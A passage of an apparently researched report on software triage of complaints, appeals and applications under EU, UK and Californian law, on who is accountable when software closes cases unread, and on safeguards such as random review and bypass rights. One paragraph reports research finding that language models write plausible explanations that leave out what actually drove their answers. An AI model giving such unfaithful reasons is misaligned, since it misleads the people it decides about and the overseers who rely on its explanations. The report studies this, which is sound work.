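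Some complaints may fall outside these rules because the duties on first reports concern illegal content. Many users instead report a post under the platform's own rules, for example by choosing "bullying" from a menu. The platform could argue that such a report was not a formal notice of illegal content and that closing it was not a decision the user could appeal. The category chosen at intake can therefore affect the user's legal rights as well as the reviewer's view of the case.

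In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult to report illegal content, and that their appeals process did not let users give explanations or supporting evidence. These findings are not a ruling, and Meta disputed them. The second is close to Fuller's point about adjudication.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which it identifies largely by their intended use. One listed use is helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a set of facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, also count when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator would probably fall into this category if an arbitration body used it in the EU.

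Other entries cover software that helps authorities examine visa applications or assess whether people qualify for public benefits. Content moderation is not on the list, so the act does not treat Meta's triage of user reports as high-risk.

Systems that do not materially influence a decision can be exempt. The exemption can cover software that performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for a human assessment, improves work a human has finished, or looks for unusual patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment. Examples in the preamble include sorting incoming documents into categories and translating them. The exemption does not apply to a listed system that profiles people.

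Sorting can be harmless, or it can decide the outcome. A court tool that labels attachments as invoices or contracts performs a narrow task, but one that labels a claim as weak, and so sends it to the back of the queue, may influence the result much more. The Brazilian system VICTOR did both kinds of work, since it separated documents and suggested which precedent an appeal raised. A supplier of a similar tool in the EU would be the first to assess whether the exemption applied, and would have to document that assessment.

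The act requires that people with suitable training and authority oversee high-risk systems. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override its output. The act also requires organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. According to Digital Policy Alert, the 2026 reform set new dates for this duty, among other provisions.

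Many of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the agreement that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses in courts, visa offices and similar settings, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage* confirms that the AI part of the Digital Omnibus is already in force. Until 2 December 2027, a court in the EU can use a listed system without meeting the act's high-risk duties, although the GDPR still applies.

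### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The government can make further rules about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

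The new law makes automated decisions easier to justify. Unless sensitive data are involved, an organisation usually no longer needs to rely on one of the three exceptions that the EU keeps. It must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The test addresses an employee who clicks to confirm 1,000 refusals more directly than it addresses software that selects cases for a careful reviewer. A British court could follow the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment and treat the selection as a separate decision, but the judgment does not bind it.

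### Substantial replacement in California

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already used the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

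The regulations define "substantially replaces" as using the software's output to make a decision without human involvement. If a loan officer reads each file properly and agrees with a credit score 99 percent of the time, the rules would probably not apply to the lender. In the EU, the score might still be an automated decision if the officer drew strongly on it.

California's rules also cover only some decisions by businesses, mainly decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or health care. People facing these decisions generally have a right to advance notice and an explanation, and can often opt out. The clinician rule for health insurers is a separate law.

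### Decisions that software supports

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) notes in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that the directive provides for human review of decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems. A worker therefore does not have to prove that the software acted alone.

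A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Under these rules, the Uber drivers would have avoided much of the argument about whether staff involvement was symbolic, although they could still have disputed the quality of the review.

EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Workers will normally need that national law to rely on the directive against a private company. Ponce Del Castillo warns that cutting back GDPR rights could make the directive's protections harder to use, because workers often need access to their data to show what happened.

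### Can a court review a triage step?

A challenge to a public body's triage may come too early, because courts usually review the final decision, not each step towards it. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency's action is generally final only if it completes the agency's decision-making process and has legal consequences. The CJEU took a similar approach to the EU's own institutions in *IBM v Commission* (1981). But a person who challenges the final decision can usually raise errors made in earlier steps.

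This approach makes sense because, if every low score could lead to a lawsuit, courts would hear many disputes that the agency might soon have settled in the person's favor. But it works only if the agency eventually makes a final decision, since a person whose application stays at the bottom of the queue has no refusal to challenge.

Automatic closure is different because it may end the process. In *SFEI v Commission* (1994), the CJEU allowed businesses to challenge a letter in which the Commission closed its file on their competition complaint. A closing message from software could have the same practical effect. A court that focused on that effect would have little reason to call the message preparatory just because no official had read the complaint.

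In the United States, the answer may depend on what the person asked for. If someone applies for a benefit and the law requires the agency to decide, a court can order the agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed. If someone reports a factory for pollution, the agency can often choose whether to pursue the report. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume that they cannot review a refusal to take enforcement action. If the same software closed both files with the same message, only the benefit applicant would have a strong claim.

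This kind of review does not generally apply to private companies, so a user would need to rely on a contract or a specific law. Under the GDPR, a user can complain to a data protection authority and then challenge its decision in court. The CJEU held that courts must review such decisions fully, rejecting SCHUFA's argument for only limited review.

### One closed complaint under each rule

Suppose a large social network hosts a fake video of a teacher making racist remarks. She reports it as illegal, and software gives her report a low priority. After 48 hours the report closes unread, and so does her appeal. The table applies the EU rules as if she lived in an EU country, and the other rules as if she lived in Britain or California.

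| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Does it cover the closed appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Possibly, if the closure was a decision that affected her significantly |
| Digital Services Act | In force | Yes, because she is owed a reasoned decision under staff supervision |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 | No, because content moderation is not a listed use |
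| UK data protection law | In force | Possibly, for much the same reason as the GDPR |
| California's privacy rules | In force, with existing users given until January 2027 | Probably not, because content moderation is not a listed type of decision |
| Platform Work Directive | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 | No, because she does not work through the platform |

The teacher's GDPR claim is also uncertain because the network's software may have rated only the video, or how quickly it was spreading, without assessing her. The GDPR's preamble describes automated decisions as evaluating "personal aspects" of someone, such as their reliability or behaviour, as SCHUFA's score did. The teacher could reply that Article 22 itself covers automated processing in general and mentions profiling only as one form of it.

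The results change if the complaint comes from a courier whose delivery app has suspended her account. The Platform Work Directive would apply once it was in national law, and California's rules could apply because she lost work. Her GDPR claim would also be stronger, since lost income is easier to show. The AI Act lists software for certain decisions about workers, so its high-risk duties could cover the system from December 2027.

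Adding a human also changes the teacher's legal position. If an employee closed the teacher's appeal after a two-second glance, the teacher could still argue in the EU and Britain that the human involvement was not meaningful. That argument would fail if a qualified reviewer read the appeal carefully but reached it four months late because the algorithm ranked it low. She would then have to show under the GDPR that the ranking was itself a decision. The DSA would give her a simpler argument, because it requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner.

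## Does a human final decision make anyone answerable for the outcome?

A human final decision makes the reviewer answerable for the cases they decide, but it usually makes no one answerable for the cases that software closed or delayed beforehand. The reviewer never saw those cases, and the managers who chose the software and its threshold seldom have to explain themselves to the people affected. A human decision-maker can also shield the institution, because the person who signed the decision is the easiest to blame when the software goes wrong.

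### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the word's frequent use as general praise for good government. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. An ombudsman with no power to fine anyone still counts as a forum, because a critical report can lead to redress.

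Publishing information does not make a platform accountable, since nobody in particular has to examine it. A platform that reports that it closed a million complaints without anyone reading them is transparent, but it is accountable only if someone, such as a regulator, can demand to know why and penalise a bad answer.

An employee who signs 1,000 refusals is accountable for them only if someone can ask the employee to justify any one of them and a poor justification has consequences.

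### Who answers for a triage error?

Suppose a council's housing office uses software to rank tenants' complaints. Staff can read only 50 complaints a week, so the manager has set the threshold for review at 0.20. One tenant writes that damp in her flat is making her child ill. The software scores her complaint at 0.18, and the office closes it unread. Four parties might have to answer for the mistake.

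| Who | What they controlled | What they could say in their defence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Decisions on escalated complaints | The complaint never reached me |
| The manager | The threshold | The budget paid for only 50 reviews a week |
| The vendor | How the software scores complaints | The office set the threshold and closed the case |
| The council | Whether to use triage and how many reviewers to employ | The software works well overall, and staff make the decisions |

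All four defences could be true. Outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Better information does not always solve it. Suppose the office wrongly closes 100 complaints in a year. Better software would have prevented 40 of these errors, more reviewers would have prevented 70, and both together would have prevented 90. The separate figures add up to 110 because either change alone would have prevented the same 20 errors. We cannot calculate whether the vendor's software or the council's staffing was responsible for those 20.

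Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out in *Computer Says No* that staff usually have no say in whether their employer adopts such a tool, yet remain responsible for decisions made with it. They argue that people can be responsible for using a system only if they have the skills and knowledge to question it. They also warn of a "responsibility vacuum", in which a task belongs to nobody. In the housing office, the vendor provides only the score and the reviewer handles only escalated complaints, so checking the closed complaints may be no one's job. Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to develop guidelines and a digital tool that help employers find such gaps before they introduce the software.

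Bovens describes several ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, start with the most senior official, pick any member, or judge each person by their own contribution. Holding the organisation to account suits the tenant best, because she can complain about the council without finding out who set the threshold. Judging individuals is fairer to the staff but requires evidence she does not have. If only the council as a whole is held to account, however, it might pay her compensation from public funds and leave the threshold unchanged. Making a named senior official answer for the threshold would reduce that risk.

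One of Olivier Sylvain's objections to Wu in his 2019 reply, *Recovering Tech's Humanity*, is that talk of inevitable automation can hide the people who make the choices on platforms. He argues that managers select the algorithms and the business design to keep users engaged. Meta's 48-hour limit on unread reports fits his argument, since somebody at the company had to choose it.

Sylvain adds that an important forum, the courts, is missing. Section 230 of the US Communications Act largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so American courts have never shown how they would ordinarily scrutinize content moderation. Repealing it might change less than he hopes, since Wu notes that the Supreme Court's broad reading of the First Amendment has also left the control of speech mostly to private companies.

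### Why keep a human at all?

Wu defended hybrid systems mainly on the grounds that people find human decisions fairer and that humans are better at hard cases. On fairness, he relied on studies by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, when they feel they had a voice and received respect.

In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), students whose views the experimenter heard before setting their work targets thought the procedure fairest. Students who could speak only after the experimenter had set the targets still thought it fairer than those who could not speak at all. This is good evidence that people value a hearing for its own sake, and it means that an institution can make people feel fairly treated without letting them influence its decisions.

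Later research partly supports Wu. In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee found that people considered software about as fair as a human manager for tasks such as scheduling work, but less fair for hiring and evaluating staff. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could interpret. The human's advantage seemed to depend more on people expecting accuracy and thoroughness than on dignity or the chance to be heard.

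That last result supports the argument of the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argued before Wu's essay appeared that people would accept AI judges that produce good decisions and good opinions, especially if they cost less. Wu replied that Volokh overstated the point but conceded that people already trust Google Maps more than a stranger's directions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. If people prefer human judges mainly because they expect them to be more accurate, better software would weaken that preference.

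Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people to rate descriptions of public decisions. Adding human oversight made an algorithm's decisions seem more legitimate, even when the system was likely to make significant errors. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman had a similar worry. According to Wu, they argued that keeping a human might preserve the legal system's public legitimacy but make it objectionably less efficient and uniform. Wu agreed that the worst hybrid would pair unthinking software with a human who is there only to appease people.

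The best answer to Re and Solow-Niederman is that an outsider can check whether a human decision-maker is real or a token. A real one has the time to read the file, the authority to change the result, and information that the software lacks. Having such a person decide is meant to make outcomes somewhat less uniform, since treating an unusual case differently may be the right decision. But the survey suggests that the public will not always notice whether the decision-maker is real or a token.

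These studies used hypothetical cases and predate the widespread use of chatbots. They also don't seem to have measured how fair people find a system in which software chooses whose case goes to a human. Someone who approves of "a human makes the final decision" may imagine that the human reads every case.

### Wu's premises in 2026

Software is faster and cheaper than people, as Wu claimed, but his claim that it can do little more than follow rules and copy patterns has not held up. Language models can often recognise a figurative threat from its context, and the American Arbitration Association uses one to draft reasoned awards. But Meta's staff still report that its automated tools handle nuance badly, so the ability is uneven.

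He also thought software could explain how it had reached a decision but not why. Language models now write fluent reasons for almost anything, but *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that those reasons may leave out what drove the answer. When the correct option in every sample question was labelled A, models chose A more often on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. A tenant who received such an explanation would be arguing against reasons that had not decided her case. People also rationalise their decisions, but a forum can question them and compare their answers with other evidence of what they knew.

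Wu's belief that hard cases need human judgment is still largely untested. In the simulated war crimes appeal described earlier, GPT-4o followed precedent, while judges were swayed by a sympathetic defendant. Re and Solow-Niederman predicted such a shift, from equitable justice, which responds to the individual case, to "codified justice", which applies rules consistently. Whether the judges' sympathy was wisdom or bias depends on which kind of justice one wants from a court.

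Human judgment in hard cases also lets legal rules develop. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, cites a reported Estonian plan for software to decide contract claims of up to 7,000 euros, with an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was developing an AI judge, but the design shows how lock-in could occur. If few losing parties appealed, judges would have few chances to notice that a rule had become outdated, and the software would keep applying it.

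### Is there a right to a human decision?

A right to a human decision would not require anyone to show that the human decides better. The law professor Aziz Huq, who examined possible justifications for such a right, describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one conscientious official looked into it. But he also describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using effective software for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to having people choose where to look, and found far fewer of the bad pipes.

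Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considered four grounds for the right:

- human decisions might be more accurate overall;
- people may have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons;
- the state may owe everyone a reasoned and individual decision;
- automated decisions may have harmful effects on society as a whole.

He concluded that none of them justifies a general right. On accuracy, he argued that machines often make fewer mistakes at tasks both can perform. He cited research suggesting that replacing judges' decisions with a forecast could cut the rate of repeat offending among people released after domestic violence arrests from 20 to 10 percent. In the Dane County trial, however, following the tool would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, so accuracy has to be established for each system.

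Huq also did not think that transparency clearly separates machines from people, since human minds are opaque too. He was wary of relying on "dignity" without a definition, and noted a survey that found Supreme Court justices using the word in five senses. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the common argument that human judgment is so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Their objection is stronger for a judge passing sentence than for an official checking whether a form is complete.

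Huq also noticed that people design and train every such system, so a right to "some human involvement" would be too easy to satisfy. The right makes sense only if it requires a human to exercise judgment after the machine has classified the person. Even this may not help the tenant, because staff at the housing office act only on the complaints that the software escalates.

He proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which people could enforce in court. Its advantage is that it applies to the triage score itself. But if it required only statistical calibration, the tenant could still lose. In the earlier worked example, calibrated scores were compatible with closing 4,000 well-founded complaints. The tenant would also need a right to challenge the threshold the office had set.

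Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that Europe's version of this right has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity. He wants the law to support human agency by other means, either alongside a human in the loop or instead of one.

### Blaming the person nearest the machine

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that call for such oversight. He argued that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies shift blame from an agency's leaders and suppliers to its front-line staff. The policies let institutions praise the software's abilities when they introduce it and point to the human when someone objects.

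Austria's employment service promoted its software for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that its counsellors had to review. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the detectives had not chosen to use the software, and the chief himself had said that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

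Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo, Müller and colleagues see the same pattern in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in March 2018. The software detected a pedestrian crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It first warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as it takes a person to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber.

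A plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada could put officials in a similar position. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), software would read the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a ruling, which at least one human referee would review. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee would sign the document unless they disagreed with it, in which case they would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

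A one-hour hearing can produce a transcript of around 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. A referee who relied on the transcript would have to skip most of it to meet the target, but would still sign the ruling. Investigating cases where referees disagree with the software is a sensible way to find its faults, but if the agency never investigates cases where they agree, signing is the safest course for a busy referee.

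Defenders of human decision-makers can reply that a named person can at least be questioned. When Fatemah Mehrara challenged the refusal of her study permit in Canada, the court could examine whether the officer's reasons made sense. An official can also refuse to sign, or tell a journalist that the software is faulty. Sometimes the operator deserves part of the blame. Green himself accepts that the Detroit officers could have investigated more thoroughly.

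This reply works for cases that a person decided. It helps the tenant much less, because a court that questioned the reviewer would learn only that the complaint had never arrived. The court would have to question the manager, and few procedures give the tenant a way to make that happen.

### Attribution and explanation

Chiodo and colleagues sort human involvement into three types. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the software proceed or stop it. In an "endpoint action", the person makes one real choice at the end. In an "involved interaction", the person and the software exchange questions and answers throughout. An arbitrator who accepts or changes a finished draft performs an endpoint action. It is an involved interaction if the arbitrator tells the software which documents matter, then corrects its account of the contract and asks for a new analysis.

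Some argue that making an award easier to explain makes it harder to say who is responsible for it. Repeated exchanges between humans and algorithms leave a record of how the award developed, but make it hard to tell which human or machine step caused a mistake. If a human instead makes a single decision at the end, everyone knows who approved the result, though the reasoning behind it may stay hidden.

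The trade-off may matter less than it seems. The signature on a decision does not necessarily identify who caused an error in it, as the Detroit case shows. If the arbitration provider is liable for the whole process, a losing party does not need to trace the error through every exchange. Arbitration law often prevents such liability, but this is a legal choice rather than a technical limit.

For cases where nobody can trace the cause, Chiodo and colleagues draw on British decisions about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma to let victims recover the full amount from any one responsible employer. Parliament's rule would suit the tenant better, because under proportional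 liability she might have to pursue both the council and the vendor, and she would bear the loss if either could not pay.

### Green's alternative

Green would require agencies to explain in writing why software is appropriate for a decision before they use it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they became. For other uses, the software's role would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the software is. People would decide alone when the decision requires a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, while trustworthy software could handle most of the decision-making when little discretion is needed. In cases between these, people would decide alone unless research shows that the software helps them.

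The agency would also need evidence that its staff can oversee the software. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then testing with the professionals who will use the software, and monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

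In the housing office, this would mean showing councillors the threshold and the expected number of wrongly closed complaints, so that they could refuse permission or pay for more reviewers. Approval in advance makes accountability easier later because it records who chose what and on what evidence. It is not itself accountability in Bovens's sense, which concerns explaining conduct after the fact.

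Written justifications can become a formality too. Canada's assessment of its visa triage, for example, rated the system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights. Green's public approval stage is meant to catch such conclusions, but that works only if someone with the time and expertise reads the report. His proposal also covers only governments. A platform's users have no elected council that can reject its triage rules, which is part of why Wu worried that hybrid systems would privatise justice.

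### Contesting a step that nobody mentions

Individual challenges could fill some of these gaps. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside rules for whole systems. People can use such a right only if they know there is something to contest. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite reports that American states using algorithms have failed to tell people that a decision had been made, explain it adequately, or say how to appeal.

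Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had trouble. Some got no instructions for starting an appeal, and others never received an answer. These people at least knew that the platform had removed something.

Triage is harder to notice because it may leave no trace the tenant can see. A tenant who hears nothing for three months cannot tell whether the office is short of staff, her letter has gone missing, or software has put her at the bottom of the queue. If the office tells her it has closed her complaint, the message may read as though an official had considered it. She might then give up, or send more photographs of the damp when the problem was that the software had classed her complaint as a routine repair.

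Suppose an office wrongly closes complaints from 1,000 tenants. If 30 percent of them learn that software closed their complaint, 40 percent of that group find out how to object, and half of those do so, the office will receive 60 objections. Even a perfect reviewer can help only those 60 people. Telling all 1,000 that software closed their complaint, with nothing else changed, would raise the number of objections to 200.

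Some of the researchers whom Lyons and colleagues discuss want people to be able to challenge the whole process, not just the final decision. An office could not sensibly hold a hearing about every change in a queue, but it could tell people when software has closed or delayed their complaint, which category it assigned, and how to ask a person to review it. These notices would prompt some unfounded objections and help a few people game the categories.

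Even with notice, tenants would have difficulty finding a pattern of errors across cases, because each tenant sees only her own. If the software regularly gives low scores to complaints written in one language, a tenant is unlikely to discover it, however well the office explains her result.

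## Which safeguards reach the cases that no human sees?

Random review of closed cases and a rule that software may make only favourable decisions can both reach complaints that no human reads, even if the complainant does nothing. A right to bypass triage helps only the people who use it. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the software's assessment improves decisions only in the cases that reach them. The table shows which of the five routes of influence (selection, order, framing, defaults and burden) each safeguard addresses.

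| Safeguard | Main route addressed | Does it reach unread cases? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of closed cases | Selection | Yes, but directly only those in the sample | Many reviews that confirm the closure |
| Right to bypass triage | Selection | Only when the complainant asks | An unpredictable number of extra reviews |
| Notice of triage, with reasons | Burden | Yes, by telling people what happened | More objections |
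| Automation of favourable outcomes only | Defaults | Yes, because a person must make every refusal | Longer queues |
| Human decides first | Framing | No | Longer reviews and some second reviewers |
| Records, published figures and audit | All five, indirectly | Only if they cover closed cases | Staff time and auditors' fees |

Much of the evidence comes from other fields, such as legal document review and medicine. There appear to be no published trials of bypass rights or triage notices in complaint systems, so estimates of their effects depend on assumptions about how many people would respond.

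### Random review

In the worked example, software closed 90,000 of 100,000 complaints, and 4,000 of those closed were well founded. A real operator would not know how many were well founded, but could estimate it by having people read 1,000 closed complaints chosen at random. About 44 of these should be well founded, because 4.4 percent of all closed complaints are.

The number in any one sample depends partly on chance. The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

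*margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)*

Here *p* is the share of well-founded complaints and *n* is the sample size. With *p* at 0.044 and *n* at 1,000, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points, so the total missed is roughly 2,850 to 5,150. If 6,000 of the escalated complaints were well founded, recall is between 54 and 68 percent. Halving the margin would take a sample four times as large.

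In large American lawsuits, each side may have to search a huge collection of documents for relevant ones, and software often does the first sort. Grossman and Cormack note that reading every document costs too much in all but the smallest cases. When lawyers use keywords to narrow the search instead, they simply presume that the excluded documents are irrelevant.

An "elusion test" checks that presumption. Reviewers read a random sample of the documents that nobody planned to review or hand over, according to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work. Courts can require such checks. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) describes a January 2018 federal court order that specified how the parties had to validate their software-assisted review and what they had to disclose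 about it.

In Germany, software sorts tax returns by risk, and officials normally deal only with the points it flags. According to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state audit office Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the law has since 2016 also required the system to send officials enough randomly selected cases for a full review. In those cases, officials may not limit themselves to the software's prompts.

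### Errors in the sample

When few closed complaints are well founded, even good reviewers can badly overestimate how many were missed. Suppose each of the 1,000 sampled complaints gets one reviewer, and reviewers decide correctly 95 percent of the time. They will uphold about 42 of the 44 well-founded complaints, but also about 48 of the 956 unfounded ones. Scaling up those 90 complaints gives an estimate of 8,100 missed, about twice the true figure.

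A second reviewer could check the 90 upheld complaints. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, both will uphold about 42 or 43 of them, which gives an estimate of around 3,800. The second reviewer should not know what the first decided, so the operator would have to mix in some complaints that the first reviewer rejected. The check would take only 90 extra readings, plus those of the rejected complaints.

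Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, stress that recall estimates are meaningful only if the people checking the documents judge them independently of the process under test. They found that lawyers seldom meet this condition, and proposed building blind checks into the review. A complaints office could do the same by mixing the sampled complaints into its reviewers' ordinary queue, since reviewers who know that the software closed a complaint may look for reasons to agree with it.

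### Why small language groups need their own samples

A random sample of all closed complaints can miss a serious problem in a small group. In the earlier example with two languages, triage had a recall of only 40 percent in the smaller language and closed 1,200 well-founded complaints. Suppose 18,000 of the 90,000 closed complaints are in that language. A random sample of 1,000 closed complaints would include about 200 of them, and about 13 of those 200 would be well founded.

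| Complaints sampled in the smaller language | Well-founded complaints expected | Range for the total missed | Range for recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 13 | 580 to 1,820 | 31% to 58% |
| 1,000 | 67 | 920 to 1,480 | 35% to 46% |

With only 200 complaints, the operator can't rule out that recall in the smaller language is close to the overall 60 percent. The larger sample clearly shows that the software works less well for people who complain in that language.

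The problem is more severe for a language that accounts for only 1 percent of closed complaints, because the overall sample would include only about ten of them. Even if a quarter of the closed complaints in that language were well founded, a sample of ten would include no well-founded complaints about 6 percent of the time. ACEDS gives a similar example for documents, in which a random sample of 383 contains 123 relevant ones, enough for a useful estimate. Sampling becomes inefficient, however, when only 1 to 3 percent of the collection is relevant.

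### What sampling cannot repair

The random sample of 1,000 is useful mainly for estimating how many well-founded complaints the operator is missing. It would directly help about 44 people and leave more than 3,900 well-founded complaints closed. Lowering the threshold would be a better way to find them. In the worked example, that brought in 2,000 more for 10,000 extra reviews, or one for every five reviews, compared with one for every 23 in the random sample.

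The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling usually takes place after a decision has taken effect and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends drawing representative samples, examining high-risk or low-confidence cases more closely, being open about the method, and using the results to improve the software and train staff. An operator that samples some groups more heavily must give each of those cases less weight when it estimates the overall total.

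Sampling also does little about framing. A reviewer who took the "pornography" label on the Instagram report at face value would have agreed with the closure, and the closure would have counted as correct. Asking some of the complainants in the sample what happened would catch more of these mistakes but cost more per case.

### A right to bypass triage

A right to bypass triage lets people insist that a human read their complaint, whatever score the software gave it. Suppose the operator tells everyone whose complaint it closed that they have this right, and 30 percent of those with well-founded complaints use it, along with 10 percent of the rest. Reviewers would receive 9,800 more complaints, of which 1,200 would be well founded. A well-founded complaint's chance of success would rise from 57 to about 68 percent.

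Lowering the threshold would raise it to 76 percent for about the same number of reviews. But a lower threshold still relies on the software's ranking, so it may not help people whose complaints the software wrongly puts at the very bottom. A bypass lets them reach a human anyway, though it works best for confident, informed and persistent people, as the low appeal rate in Medicare Advantage suggests.

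The right does little good if software also sorts the bypass requests, as Meta's did with the Instagram user's appeal. If 20,000 people ask and the operator can read only 10,000 requests, it could choose by lottery. Everyone would have an even chance, and nobody could improve theirs by writing a longer or more alarming complaint. A lottery ignores urgency, so the operator might reserve some places for requests about threats to someone's safety or health.

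### Notice and reasons

A bypass depends on notifying the complainant, as the example of the council housing office showed. The notice is most useful if it names the category the software assigned, because the complainant can then correct a wrong category.

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends explanations detailed enough for people to understand, review and challenge an automated decision. It also suggests collecting feedback through forms, appeals and anonymous error reports, because the people affected can see problems that developers and auditors miss. This feedback can show what kinds of mistakes the software makes, but not how common they are.

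Operators may object that explaining the categories helps people game them. A complainant who learns that "health risk" leads to faster review may claim one. For a similar reason, German law lets tax authorities keep the details of their risk-sorting secret. In a 2016 statement to the German parliament, the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, argued that the authorities must be able to function even if the criteria leak, and should therefore keep as little secret as possible.

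A notice can name the category without revealing the score or how the software calculated it. The operator can also ask for evidence that is harder to invent, such as a doctor's letter, though this makes more work for people with genuine complaints. Random review is the hardest of these safeguards to manipulate, because complainants cannot influence which cases it selects.

Some operators may want to block people who repeatedly misuse the system. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints and, if they continue, to suspend the handling of their complaints. Such a suspension is fair only if a human has read the earlier complaints. Otherwise, the software could keep closing someone's valid complaints, and that person could then be blocked for making them.

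### Automating only favourable outcomes

One safeguard lets software grant a request but allows only a person to refuse it, as in Canada's visitor visa system. This prevents automatic refusals, but applicants whom the software does not approve have to wait for a person to decide.

Whether they are worse off depends largely on staffing. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications for a benefit and its staff can decide 100 a week. If software approves 500 of them, the staff can finish the other 500 in five weeks, instead of taking ten weeks to decide all 1,000. If management responds by cutting capacity to 40 a week, those 500 take twelve and a half weeks.

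The mix of cases that staff see also changes. If 800 of 1,000 applicants qualify and software approves 500 applicants, 495 of whom qualify, then only 305 of the 500 left for staff qualify. That is 61 percent, compared with 80 percent of all applicants. This may make staff more suspicious, so the office should check whether they begin to refuse more people who qualify.

The rule is hard to apply to disputes between two people, because a decision that favours one goes against the other. Taking down a video, for example, helps the person it mocks but restricts the person who posted it. The rule works better for visas, benefits and insurance, where approval rarely harms another individual.

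A rule that lets software uphold complaints but not close them would also be hard to apply to the 100,000 complaints in the worked example. Tens of thousands would stay open until someone had time to read them. Unless the operator added reviewers, people whose complaints would have been wrongly closed would instead wait almost indefinitely.

### Letting the human decide first

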